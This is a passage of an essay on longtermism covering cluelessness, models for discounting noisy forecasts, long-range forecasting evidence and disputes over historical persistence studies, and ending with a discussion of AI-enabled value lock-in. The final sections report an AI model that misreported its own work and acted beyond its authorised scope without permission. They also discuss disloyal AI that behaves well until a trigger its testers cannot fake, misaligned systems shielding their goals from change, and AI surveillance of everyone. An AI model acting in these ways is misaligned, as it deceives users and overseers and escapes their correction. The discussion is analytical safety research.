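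The war story's conclusion is easier to overturn. If the war had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity instead of 5, avoiding it would be better. Even at 5 per cent, the survivors would have to stay more cautious for about 5,000 years before the lesson made up for the risk of the war. If the lesson had a 50 per cent chance of being lost each century, the rate Schwitzgebel uses to illustrate causal chains, it would last that long in about one case in a quadrillion.

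The stories also aren't mirror images of the case for preventing extinction, as the two dictator stories are of each other. They rest on different claims about animals, evolution and fear, so the Principle of Indifference gives no reason to assign the stories and that case equal weight. They do show that it is very easy to produce a plausible story with numbers attached. That should lower a reader's confidence in similar stories *for* an intervention, including the researcher's own story about how her standard might one day save humanity. But it doesn't follow that she should be equally confident in the stories for and against an intervention. Schwitzgebel himself thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over the next thousand years.

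Schwitzgebel also has a version of the argument that involves infinity. If the universe lasts for ever, and chance fluctuations occasionally produce new galaxies, almost every action will have infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects. The expected value of giving a million dollars to charity is then some finite benefit plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and so is the expected value of burning down a neighbour's house. A credence of 0.1 per cent in such a universe is enough to make the calculation undefined. One reply is to ignore whatever happens after the universe has run down, because effects there are pure chance. Schwitzgebel answers that anyone who does this accepts his main point, since ignorance could equally justify an earlier cut-off. Other replies change decision theory so that it compares options without first totalling each one, either by comparing them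 place by place or by adding up the differences a choice makes to probabilities. He doubts that any of these works for every infinite universe that might be real. But the problem isn't specific to longtermism, because without some such change or cut-off, even the effects expected next week can't give the charity a higher expected value than the arson.

### Shrinking a noisy forecast

Many forecasts are only partly reliable, and become less so the further ahead they reach. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) worked out how much weight an altruist should give to such forecasts. In his Bayesian model, the altruist starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in.

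Let *u*(*t*) be the true benefit of an action in year *t*. The altruist can't observe it, but a cost-effectiveness study gives her a signal, *s*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*), where *ε*(*t*) is random error. The error averages zero, so the study isn't biased, but its variance, *f*(*t*), grows with *t*. Her prior belief about the benefit is a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Her best estimate after seeing the study is then *D*(*t*) × *s*(*t*), where

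*D*(*t*) = σ² / (σ² + *f*(*t*)).

Suppose the study predicts a benefit of 100 units in some future year. If the noise variance for that year equals the prior variance, *D* is a half and she should expect 50 units. If the noise variance is nine times the prior variance, *D* is a tenth and she should expect 10. Her estimate falls because she has less reason to believe the study's prediction. She cares no less about people in the future, and the effect itself may be as large as ever.

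Webb illustrates this with two programmes. One distributes bed nets, which a study predicts will produce 100 QALYs a year for 70 years. The other is predicted to produce nothing for 200 years and then 50 QALYs a year until year 1000. Taken literally, the predictions total 7,000 QALYs for the nets and 40,000 for the slower programme. If the noise grows linearly and equals the prior variance after 100 years, the totals shrink to about 5,300 and 6,500, so the slower programme still produces more. If the noise reaches that level after only ten years, the totals are about 2,100 and 800, and the nets produce more. The totals are equal if the noise takes about 71 years to reach that level.

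The shape of the curve matters even more over very long periods. If the noise grows as *t*^β and a study predicts the same benefit every year forever, the shrunken benefits add up to infinity when β is 1 or less. When β is greater than 1, their total is finite, and a large enough benefit in the near future can exceed it.

The estimate shrinks to zero only because the prior mean is zero. With a prior mean of *m*, the estimate is *D* × *s* + (1 − *D*) × *m*, which approaches *m* as the noise grows. Suppose the researcher believes, before looking at her own project, that a typical new standard does 10 units of harm a year through paperwork and false confidence, so *m* = −10. Her study predicts a benefit of 100. If *D* is a tenth, her estimate is 10 − 9 = 1. If *D* is a twentieth because the forecast is for a more distant year, her estimate is 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, and the same predicted benefit now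 counts against the project. Her estimate therefore depends heavily on which group of past projects she takes as typical.

The model also holds the prior variance constant, which is hard to reconcile with Greaves's description of effects that multiply. If the variance of an action's possible effects grows as fast as the variance of the noise, *D* never falls.

Unpredictable events don't always require shrinkage, either. An insurer may know that a certain kind of driver costs £300 a year on average. That figure will be wrong by thousands of pounds for particular drivers, but this gives the insurer no reason to shrink it. Shrinkage corrects for errors in the forecast. Simple cluelessness involves only later accidents that are as likely to help as to harm, and these don't require shrinkage. Webb also accepts that his model suits ordinary actions better than attempts to reach or avoid an attractor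 state.

### How far ahead people can forecast

There is little data on how quickly the noise grows. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to score.

Most of the existing evidence is about forecasts of *states*, such as whether a certain country will have nuclear weapons. Someone choosing between actions needs forecasts of *effects*, meaning the difference between what happens if she acts and if she doesn't. In his Manifund funding proposal, *Superforecaster predictions of long term impacts*, the economist David Bernard calls these impact forecasts and describes them as understudied. Skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. An analyst might correctly predict that Pakistan will test a bomb and have no idea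 whether a particular treaty would have prevented it. A doctor can know that a vaccine halves the risk of infection without knowing when the next epidemic will come.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest careful test of state forecasts. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 the researchers could score all of them. Both groups judged whether countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also judged whether national borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly. Over 25 years, 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions ended in a change.

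They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against the non-specialists' 0.092, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. Even so, both groups did better on borders than a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

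This counts against the idea that foresight always runs out within a decade. Schwitzgebel cites earlier work by Tetlock as evidence that the accuracy of expert forecasts in politics and economics declines towards chance over five to ten years. That may be true of many subjects, but not of all. The new result is modest, though, because only four of the forecasters in 1988 counted as nuclear specialists, and the coarse scale led people to answer "zero" to 65 per cent of all the questions. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the result depended on luck. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

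*Forecasting Social Science*, by DellaVigna and Vivalt, analysed 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects posted on a forecasting website from 2020 to 2024. Among the 66 projects with results, forecasters on average overestimated the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. The researcher should therefore expect the standard to achieve less than she hopes, even in the near term.

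Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a study by Bernard, comes closest to measuring Webb's *f*(*t*). Bernard used eight randomised trials in poor countries, including one of deworming in Kenya and one of psychotherapy in Pakistan, with forecasts 1 to 20 years ahead. The forecasts came from a statistical method rather than people's judgement. The method estimates from one group of people how early outcomes relate to later ones, then uses a trial's early results to predict its later results. Bernard could compare predictions of the same outcome made from two years of data and from six, so differences in difficulty between questions didn't distort the trend.

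The method underestimated benefits slightly, by 0.047 standard deviations, and Bernard corrected for this. The variance of the remaining error grew by 0.0009 a year. He used the variance of the true long-run effects, 0.054, as the variance of the prior, so a forecast loses half its weight after about 62 years. If noise grew at that rate, the bed nets in Webb's example would narrowly beat the slower programme.

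| Assumption about the noise | Years until a forecast has 10% of its weight | Years until it has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily at the central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Grows steadily at the top of the 95% confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| Grows faster and faster (β = 1.5) | 68 | 337 |
| Grows more and more slowly (β = 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

Under the central estimate, a forecast keeps about 6 per cent of its weight after a thousand years. It keeps 0.2 per cent under the accelerating curve and 38 per cent under the slowing one. Twenty years of data can't distinguish between these curves, and Rethink Priorities calls the assumption that a steady trend continues indefinitely "heroic". The confidence interval for the yearly growth in noise includes zero, in which case distance in time wouldn't reduce a forecast's weight. At 6 per cent, a long-run benefit would need to be only about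 seventeen times as large as a near-term one to count equally. That discount is mild compared with the amounts of value longtermists have in mind.

The trials may also be unusually easy to predict, since researchers are more likely to return after many years to a programme that worked well at first. And each trial compares people who received help with similar people who didn't, which captures the direct effects of the help. If the researcher's standard changes habits across the whole industry, laboratories that never adopted it change too, so comparing them with laboratories that did would miss much of the indirect effect she was trying to predict.

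## What historical studies show about lasting effects

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of how long effects last, because they assign help at random, but few follow people for more than two decades. Some effects last for years. The long-run effects in Bernard's eight trials, which include the Kenyan deworming trial, had a typical spread of about 0.23 standard deviations. If every effect had faded to nothing, there would have been no spread.

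Early education is the standard example of an effect that fades. Children who attend a preschool programme often start school with higher test scores than other children, but their lead tends to shrink over the next few years. One explanation is that the other children learn the same things a little later. In Tarsney's terms, this is a positive nullifying event, because the other children reach the target state without the programme.

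Economists study longer periods by comparing places that a past event affected differently, such as bombed and unbombed towns. They call this field persistence studies.

### Cities and districts after bombing

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the Allied bombing of Japan to test whether a violent shock permanently changes the relative sizes of cities. If city sizes follow a random walk, a city that loses a fifth of its people should stay a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been. If size depends on permanent advantages, such as a harbour or a fertile plain, the city should grow back to its former relative size.

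They compared the growth of 303 cities during and just after the war (1940 to 1947) with their growth from 1947 to 1960. Wartime growth also reflected older trends, so they isolated the effect of bombing by predicting wartime growth from deaths and destroyed buildings per head. In their regression, a coefficient of 0 would mean that the damage was permanent, and −1 that the cities had recovered completely. The estimate was −1.05. With prewar growth taken into account, it was −0.76, so about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960. By 1965 it had reached −1.03, though the margin of error still allows for almost 30 per cent of the loss to have remained.

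In most cities, people had fled and could go home, since the bombs killed only about 1 per cent of residents on average even where there were casualties. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test because the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 per cent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 per cent of Nagasaki's, figures that Davis and Weinstein consider too low. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima a little more slowly than most. In a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city also recovered the specific industries it had before.

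Miguel and Roland, in *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, compared more and less heavily bombed areas across 584 Vietnamese districts. American planners might have chosen targets that were already unusually poor or rich, so Miguel and Roland also used a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South, to predict how heavily it was bombed. They found no robust negative effect on consumption, poverty rates, infrastructure, literacy or population density through 2002, more than 25 years after the bombing ended.

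The two countries seem to have recovered for different reasons. The most heavily destroyed Japanese cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and government rebuilding money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *War and Economic Development in Vietnam and Sierra Leone*, a summary of Miguel's project, credits Vietnam's recovery largely to heavy state investment after the war. Vietnam's damage faded in part because people set out to repair it. They would have had no reason to undo a benefit or an unnoticed harm, so other kinds of effect may not fade as quickly.

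Not every bombed place recovered. West German cities recovered as Japanese cities had, but East German cities did not, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) links the American bombing of Laos to slower growth and a delayed move out of farming. Unexploded bombs are still in the ground there, so part of the cause has lasted along with the effect.

All these studies measure differences between places within a country. If the bombing made the whole of Vietnam poorer, comparing its districts would not show it. Thorstad, who relies on the Japanese and Vietnamese results, claims only that many of the local effects people might have expected from the atomic bombings did not last. He leaves open whether the bombings, which ended a major war, had other significant long-term effects.

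Past and present can be strongly correlated even if the effects of every particular event soon disappear. In the Japanese study, Davis and Weinstein also traced the population density of 39 regions back 8,000 years, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods. The regions' ranking in 1998 has a correlation of 0.71 with their ranking in the year 725 and 0.31 with their Stone Age ranking. The pattern of settlement has lasted for more than a millennium, and the cities recovered from one of history's most destructive bombing campaigns within twenty years. Davis and Weinstein think geography explains both facts, because the same coasts and plains attract people in every century.

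### Slave trades, forced labour and the plough

Several well-known studies report that particular events or practices had effects that lasted centuries. Nathan Nunn's 2008 study of 52 African countries found that those from which traders took the most slaves are poorer today. In 2010, Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a system that the Spanish colonial government used to force communities in Peru and Bolivia to send men to work in mines. She compared places on either side of its old boundary and found more poverty inside it, about two centuries after the system ended. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn reported in 2013 that societies whose ancestors farmed with the plough still divide labour more sharply between men and women than societies whose ancestors used hand tools.

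Jaime Sevilla reviewed studies of this kind in *Persistence: a critical review* (2023), a supplement to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He estimates, using what he calls a naive aggregation, that a place one standard deviation higher on the historical variable is about 0.28 standard deviations higher on the modern one. An effect of that size would account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the modern variable if the regression included nothing else. He concludes that the studies together provide moderate evidence of long-term causal effects that pass from parents to children.

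He also says a convincing study would need a correlation that survives different sets of controls, and a natural experiment in which something close to chance decided which places the event affected. It should then look at the children of immigrants. If the children of people from plough-farming societies keep those societies' attitudes in a country with different laws and soil, the attitudes are more likely to persist through culture than because of place.

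Countries where states have existed for a long time tend to be richer today. In a study by Putterman and Weil, which the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth discusses in *Persistence* (2020), this relationship becomes much stronger when researchers follow people instead of territory. The United States, for example, then counts as having a long history of statehood, because most Americans descend from people who came from old states. If geography alone were responsible, tracking ancestry should not have strengthened the relationship so much.

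Voth also compares incomes directly and reports that a country's income in 1500 explains only about 20 per cent of the variation in incomes in 1998. As examples of countries changing places, he notes that the sugar islands of the Caribbean were once among the richest places on Earth and that South Korea was poor two generations ago.

### Why neighbouring places mislead the tests

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, argues that much of this apparent persistence comes from misused statistics. An ordinary significance test treats each place as independent evidence, but neighbouring places resemble one another, so a hundred villages may provide no more evidence than ten. Broad geographic trends can also create correlations between unrelated variables. In Italy, for example, a medieval variable that is higher in the north will correlate with almost any modern variable that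 is also higher there, whether or not one caused the other.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how often unrelated variables can appear related when each varies smoothly across a map. They simulated 250 towns scattered over a square, each with a "historical" value and a "modern" value that were generated independently but varied smoothly from place to place. The size of a *t*-statistic indicates how strongly the data seem to support an effect. When there is no effect, it should exceed 2 in only about one test in twenty, but it did so in 38 per cent of the simulations. It exceeded 4 in 8 per cent of them, although an ordinary test implies that this should happen less than once in ten thousand tries.

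Kelly checked 25 published studies in *Understanding Persistence* and found that simple controls for spatial trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly later re-analysed a leading result from each of 30 studies. They fitted a flexible surface to the map to absorb broad trends, then divided the map into a few large blocks, usually four, so that near neighbours would not count as independent evidence. Where the historical variable was continuous, they tested the method by replacing that variable with artificial spatial noise. In most cases, the method produced false positives at about the intended rate.

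Most of the original studies reported *p*-values of about 0.001 or lower. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. After the corrections, only two of the 30 were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. The table gives the *p*-values for the three studies above and for a fourth, on medieval pogroms.

| Historical variable and modern outcome | Observations | As first specified | With a simple spatial trend | With the full correction |
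|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trades and African incomes | 52 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| *Mita* and poverty in Peru | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Plough use and women's roles | 139 | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Black Death pogroms and Nazi-era anti-Semitism | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

The effects could still exist. With four blocks, a *t*-statistic has to reach 3.2 instead of about 2 to count as significant, so the test will miss many real effects of moderate size. For the slave trades, Conley and Kelly think a less demanding test is adequate, and it gives a p-value of 0.09. They say that the legacies of history could be as overwhelming as their proponents insist or as trivial as most historians suspect, and that the available data can't settle which. These results weaken the support that the original studies gave for persistence, but they add no evidence that effects fade.

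When Conley and Kelly estimated the effects block by block, two-thirds of the studies had at least one block where the effect was opposite to the overall result. This weakens the case for a general historical mechanism more than the paper's other result does.

### How persistence researchers have replied

Voth had already answered the first wave of criticism in 2020. He admits that researchers can try many combinations of variables until one gives a significant result, and that they often attribute a correlation to the wrong cause. He still concludes that persistence is real and wants research on when it breaks down. He is sceptical of a study by Comin, Easterly and Gong, which found that technology in 1000 BC predicts national income today. In their data, technology in 1000 BC poorly predicts technology in the year 0 or in 1500, and it is hard to see how an influence could be weak for 2,500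 years and then become strong. Conley and Kelly's re-analysis supports his doubts about this study, since the *p*-value rises from 0.002 to 0.83 once they add a simple trend.

Voth has more faith in studies that measure nearly the same trait at both dates, because parents can pass an attitude directly to their children. He and Nico Voigtländer, for example, reported that German towns that attacked their Jewish communities during the Black Death, in 1348 and 1349, were more anti-Semitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Joseph Francis has since recoded their historical sources with large language models and called the result fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated* (2026), Voigtländer and Voth reply that most of the individual outcomes remain statistically significant with his codings, about 8 per cent of which differ from theirs. They add that the results are nearly identical when they compare towns only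 with others nearby.

That comparison partly answers Kelly's objection, because two towns in the same district share regional trends. It is the best evidence here for a cultural effect lasting more than five hundred years, but it comes from the original researchers defending their own work, and the *p*-value of 0.07 in the table leaves some doubt.

A study by Giuliano and Nunn found that people attach less importance to tradition if their ancestors lived in an unstable climate. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the study's text with its computer code and found several major inconsistencies, some of which remained after a published correction. Once the code matched the text, the relationship between ancestral climate and the importance of tradition was less clear-cut.

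The two camps now agree more on method. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software that other researchers can use to test for spurious spatial results of this general kind. These tests could overturn findings that Voth once defended.

### Are lasting effects rare?

Thorstad uses this literature to support *persistence scepticism*, the view that most actions have no large and lasting effect on the long-term future. He expects the probability of a long-run effect to fall quickly as the size of the effect grows. If so, large effects that last should be hard for economists to find, and he thinks they have been. He cites the results from Japan and Vietnam because the bombing there affected so many people that lasting damage would not have been surprising.

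He discounts the positive findings because many are controversial and he considers them rare compared with the negative ones. Most also concern events whose short-term effects were about as important as their claimed long-term effects. The slave trades, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, and the plough greatly raised farm output. These findings therefore give little support to the idea that an action can matter mainly through its distant consequences.

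Kelly's work supports the first of these objections. The second is weaker, because nobody has drawn a random sample of past actions and counted how many still matter. Economists choose which events to study, and Voth writes that the same literature has uncovered a startlingly wide range of things with causes far in the past.

The third may partly reflect how economists choose their cases. To study persistence, they need an event that left records in dozens or hundreds of places, and such events were usually important at the time. A pamphlet that sold forty copies and slowly changed what people thought acceptable would not appear in the data. Thorstad's objection still matters for the researcher's incident-reporting standard, because the standard's short-term effects are small and this literature has no well-supported example of a small event with large effects centuries later.

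The bombing studies are also a poor guide to her case because they concern buildings and populations, which people had strong reasons to restore. A reporting standard is more like the attitudes and institutions in the slave-trade, *mita* and plough studies, where the claims of persistence are strongest and the statistics are most disputed.

### The abolition of slavery

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen, and that it has lasted. Slavery was legal in a great many societies for most of recorded history. He argues that economic growth would not necessarily have ended it, and that much depended on a moral campaign that began among a small number of Quakers. No regression could establish this claim of *path dependence*, which means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that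 could easily have gone otherwise.

Early anti-slavery campaigners worked mostly by changing what other people found acceptable, so their influence was indirect, like the researcher's. An early anti-slavery tract had almost no immediate effect. Abolition as a whole fits Thorstad's pattern, since it freed hundreds of thousands of people in the British colonies within a few years. But the individual acts that contributed to abolition often did not fit it, and they are the better comparison for a reporting standard.

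How long the difference lasts depends on the two rates in Tarsney's model, the chance that slavery returns and the chance that abolition would have come anyway. We have some evidence about the first. Britain has not restored legal slavery in almost two centuries, and every government now formally forbids it. But reversal is possible, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each put millions of people into forced labour in the twentieth century.

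The second rate is much harder to estimate, because there is only one history to look at. Dozens of countries abolished slavery, but like Kelly's towns, they are not independent observations. Britain used treaties and naval patrols to press other governments to follow it, and campaigners copied one another's methods across borders. This copying fits MacAskill's account, in which the change spread from a few sources, but it also means that nobody can tell how often abolition would have started somewhere else. Suppose that, if the Quakers had failed, another movement would have succeeded a hundred years later. The Quakers would then have prevented a century of slavery, an immense good, without changing anything about the year 3000.

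Thorstad mentions the Roman sack of Carthage, which strengthened Rome and changed the course of Western civilisation. He writes that even with two thousand years of hindsight, it is very difficult to say whether the sack's effect on people today was good or bad.

### From centuries to millions of years

Choosing examples because they lasted biases the sample. Imagine a thousand past changes in social norms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of disappearing. About seven will still exist after 500 years. A historian who starts from present-day attitudes and looks for their origins will find only those seven, and may conclude that norms last for 500 years, when the average in this example is a century. To estimate the yearly chance that a norm disappears, she would have to list the campaigns and reforms of some past period before knowing which succeeded, and follow all of them forward.

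Persistence studies can also underestimate lasting effects, because comparisons between places can't detect an effect that reached every place equally. If the invention of printing changed attitudes to evidence all over the world, there is no unaffected region left to compare. Thorstad acknowledges that the methods of these studies may keep the field from examining some kinds of lasting effect.

Even an unbiased example provides only limited evidence about how long effects last. Take the person from the earlier calculation, who has 99 per cent credence in a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year and 1 per cent in a very low one. Suppose she chooses a reform at random from a list made in 1826 and finds that it is still in force in 2026. At the higher rate, a reform had about a 14 per cent chance of surviving that long, so her credence in the very low rate should rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per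 cent. If she had chosen the reform *because* it was still in force, its survival would not be evidence about the rate, and her credence should stay at 1 per cent.

Longer records would quickly rule out high hazard rates, but they couldn't distinguish between low ones. At a rate of one in a million per year, an effect has a 99.2 per cent chance of lasting 8,000 years, the span of the Japanese settlement data. At one in a hundred million, the chance is 99.99 per cent. Yet in Tarsney's model of a civilisation that spreads to other stars, the grant is worth nearly ten thousand times as much at the lower rate.

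Extrapolating from these records also assumes that whatever undid past effects will continue at the same pace. All the evidence comes from societies in which everyone died within about a century and each generation had to learn its values from the one before. Advanced AI might remove that source of change, and effects could then fade far more slowly than they did in the past.

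## How advanced AI could make values or power permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

They argue that an AI-run institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals, that AI systems could carry out those goals faithfully, and that an institution that started with enough power could stop anyone or anything from disrupting it.

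### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is a wave of settlers leaving Earth in many directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again.

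They worry most about *global value lock-in*. Before it happens, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that set. The term also covers lock-in that eventually ends, as long as it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

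In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord earlier defined lock-in as making key aspects of civilisation's future almost impossible to change, which leaves unclear who must be unable to change them. An immortal dictator who could free his subjects tomorrow but never will is a problem for this definition, because he is able to change the world. The newer definition from Finnveden and colleagues counts this case as lock-in, because a well-informed observer could predict that his subjects will stay unfree. They admit, however, that their definition doesn't distinguish a leader who rashly fixes his current opinions from a society that has reflected for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

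MacAskill adopts their definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward because no sharp line separates it from weaker kinds of influence. For example, if the United States rather than China became the dominant world power, that could affect how good the distant future is even if the US government later changed beyond recognition. He looks instead for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the future's expected value. The last condition excludes permanent effects that nobody could have foreseen, such as the descendants of the engineer the laboratory hired because of the reporting standard.

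### Storing goals without errors

People who want to know what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology can only reread the text. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI would let an institution keep a much fuller record of its founders' views. The institution could store a working copy of a founder's brain in software, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length, and consult it when a new dilemma came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

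Computers can keep such a record intact by storing many copies of it. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year, and the computer resets all the copies to the majority value at the end of each year. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years; with eleven, about once in 2.3 billion years. With 41 copies of every digit, a file of a trillion digits would have roughly a one in 4.5 billion chance of acquiring any error over a billion years. Existing error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with far less storage.

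Errors can affect calculations as well as files, but a computer system can run each part of a calculation on several machines and use the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each part grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length. A calculation with 10^26 operations is a million times as long as one with 10^20, but needs only about 30 per cent more machines for each part.

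These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy in the building. The institution would therefore have to spread its copies around the world. After that, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate effort could erase them all.

Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument solid, and it is hard to dispute. But storage alone achieves very little. The researcher's incident-reporting standard could stay on a disk for a million years without an error, even if no laboratory followed it.

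### AI systems that carry out the goals

The founders of an institution have always had to rely on people with desires of their own. If AGI did all the work instead, and the founders could solve the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), the institution would no longer depend on anyone's loyalty.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved AI alignment, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so an institution's founders wouldn't have to control anything much smarter than themselves. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would leave it free to use AI that was slow and expensive to check. The AI's goals could also be slightly wrong. For example, a system that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases and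 still stop every serious violation.

Aligned AI systems might not stay aligned. Error correction protects a stored file, but it doesn't prevent a system that is working properly from changing as it learns. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, an institution could protect that file. But human values seem to be mixed in with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI values are too, experience could alter them.

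Suppose an institution set up to preserve democracy must decide, after 10,000 years, whether a new kind of digital mind may vote. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it start many fresh copies of its original AI, give them the relevant facts in different orders, and compare their conclusions. For everyday work, it could reset its AI systems often and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. If one system's values drifted at random, the others would outvote it.

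Voting, like storage, corrects errors only when they are independent. An argument that changes one copy's values will probably change the values of every copy that hears it. To prevent this, an institution could refuse to consider the argument, halt all philosophy, or also halt technological progress so that no unfamiliar dilemmas arise. Finnveden and colleagues describe these measures as possible but don't recommend them.

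Tests could also miss a disloyal AI system that behaved well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise its systems more closely whenever such an input appeared, or inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less certain of this step than of the other two, because they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

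### Evidence from GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, AI companies were struggling to get even a much less demanding kind of obedience from their models. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could complete long tasks without human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

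OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version lost at least some of that gain. The loss came from training a new version, not from the slow drift in a working system's goals that worries Finnveden and colleagues. An institution that never replaced its AI would avoid this problem, but one that kept improving its systems would have to pass on their goals intact at every upgrade, much as human societies must with every generation.

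The tests did find the fault before release, which counts in favour of the checks that Finnveden and colleagues propose, at least for faults that testers know to look for. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. A company with competitors can't sell a model that gives up whenever a task gets difficult, but a dominant institution could accept that flaw to keep the model within scope.

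OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after cancelling its prior release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. Part of its solution was to limit what the systems could reach, which doesn't depend on their having the right goals.

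This makes it less likely that the first people able to build a very stable institution could also choose exactly what it pursues, though faithful AI may still be possible after decades or centuries of research.

Error correction might make the wrong goals permanent, because it preserves a mistake as exactly as it preserves what the founders intended. Suppose a company trains an AI system to finish tasks, and the system comes to value finishing them whether or not anyone has authorised it to. If the company then uses that system as the standard for checking every later one, its successors will pass only if they share the fault. A system with long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to protect those goals from change, because a successor with different goals would not pursue them.

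Finnveden and colleagues think that if people fail to solve the alignment problem, misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world. They leave open whether such a world would be stable. The case for stability is weaker than for an institution people designed to last, because misaligned systems would have to keep their successors loyal and might fight one another. But a failure of alignment isn't a reason to expect human history to go on as before.

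### Preventing disruption

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. An institution as vulnerable to them as humanity is today would last about a million years on average if nothing else threatened it.

Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to be much safer from natural threats than a human one. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because the dust blocks sunlight and kills crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. They would also be immune to disease. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, but an institution would have plenty of time to reach other stars before then.

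Human opponents are harder to dismiss as a threat. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that its AI systems outnumber everyone who might resist. They calculate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Assigning one AI guard to each of eight billion people would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the cost would be about $3 trillion a year after thirty years. They doubt that the institution would need nearly this much surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

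They are least sure about cybersecurity. Thousands of identical copies protect an institution against fires and earthquakes, but one software flaw could affect them all. An alien civilisation might also be stronger than the institution, although they think any first encounter is probably billions of years away.

### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting everything stagnate. They are more cautious about a trillion years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and they would put the probability at at least 20 per cent in any case.

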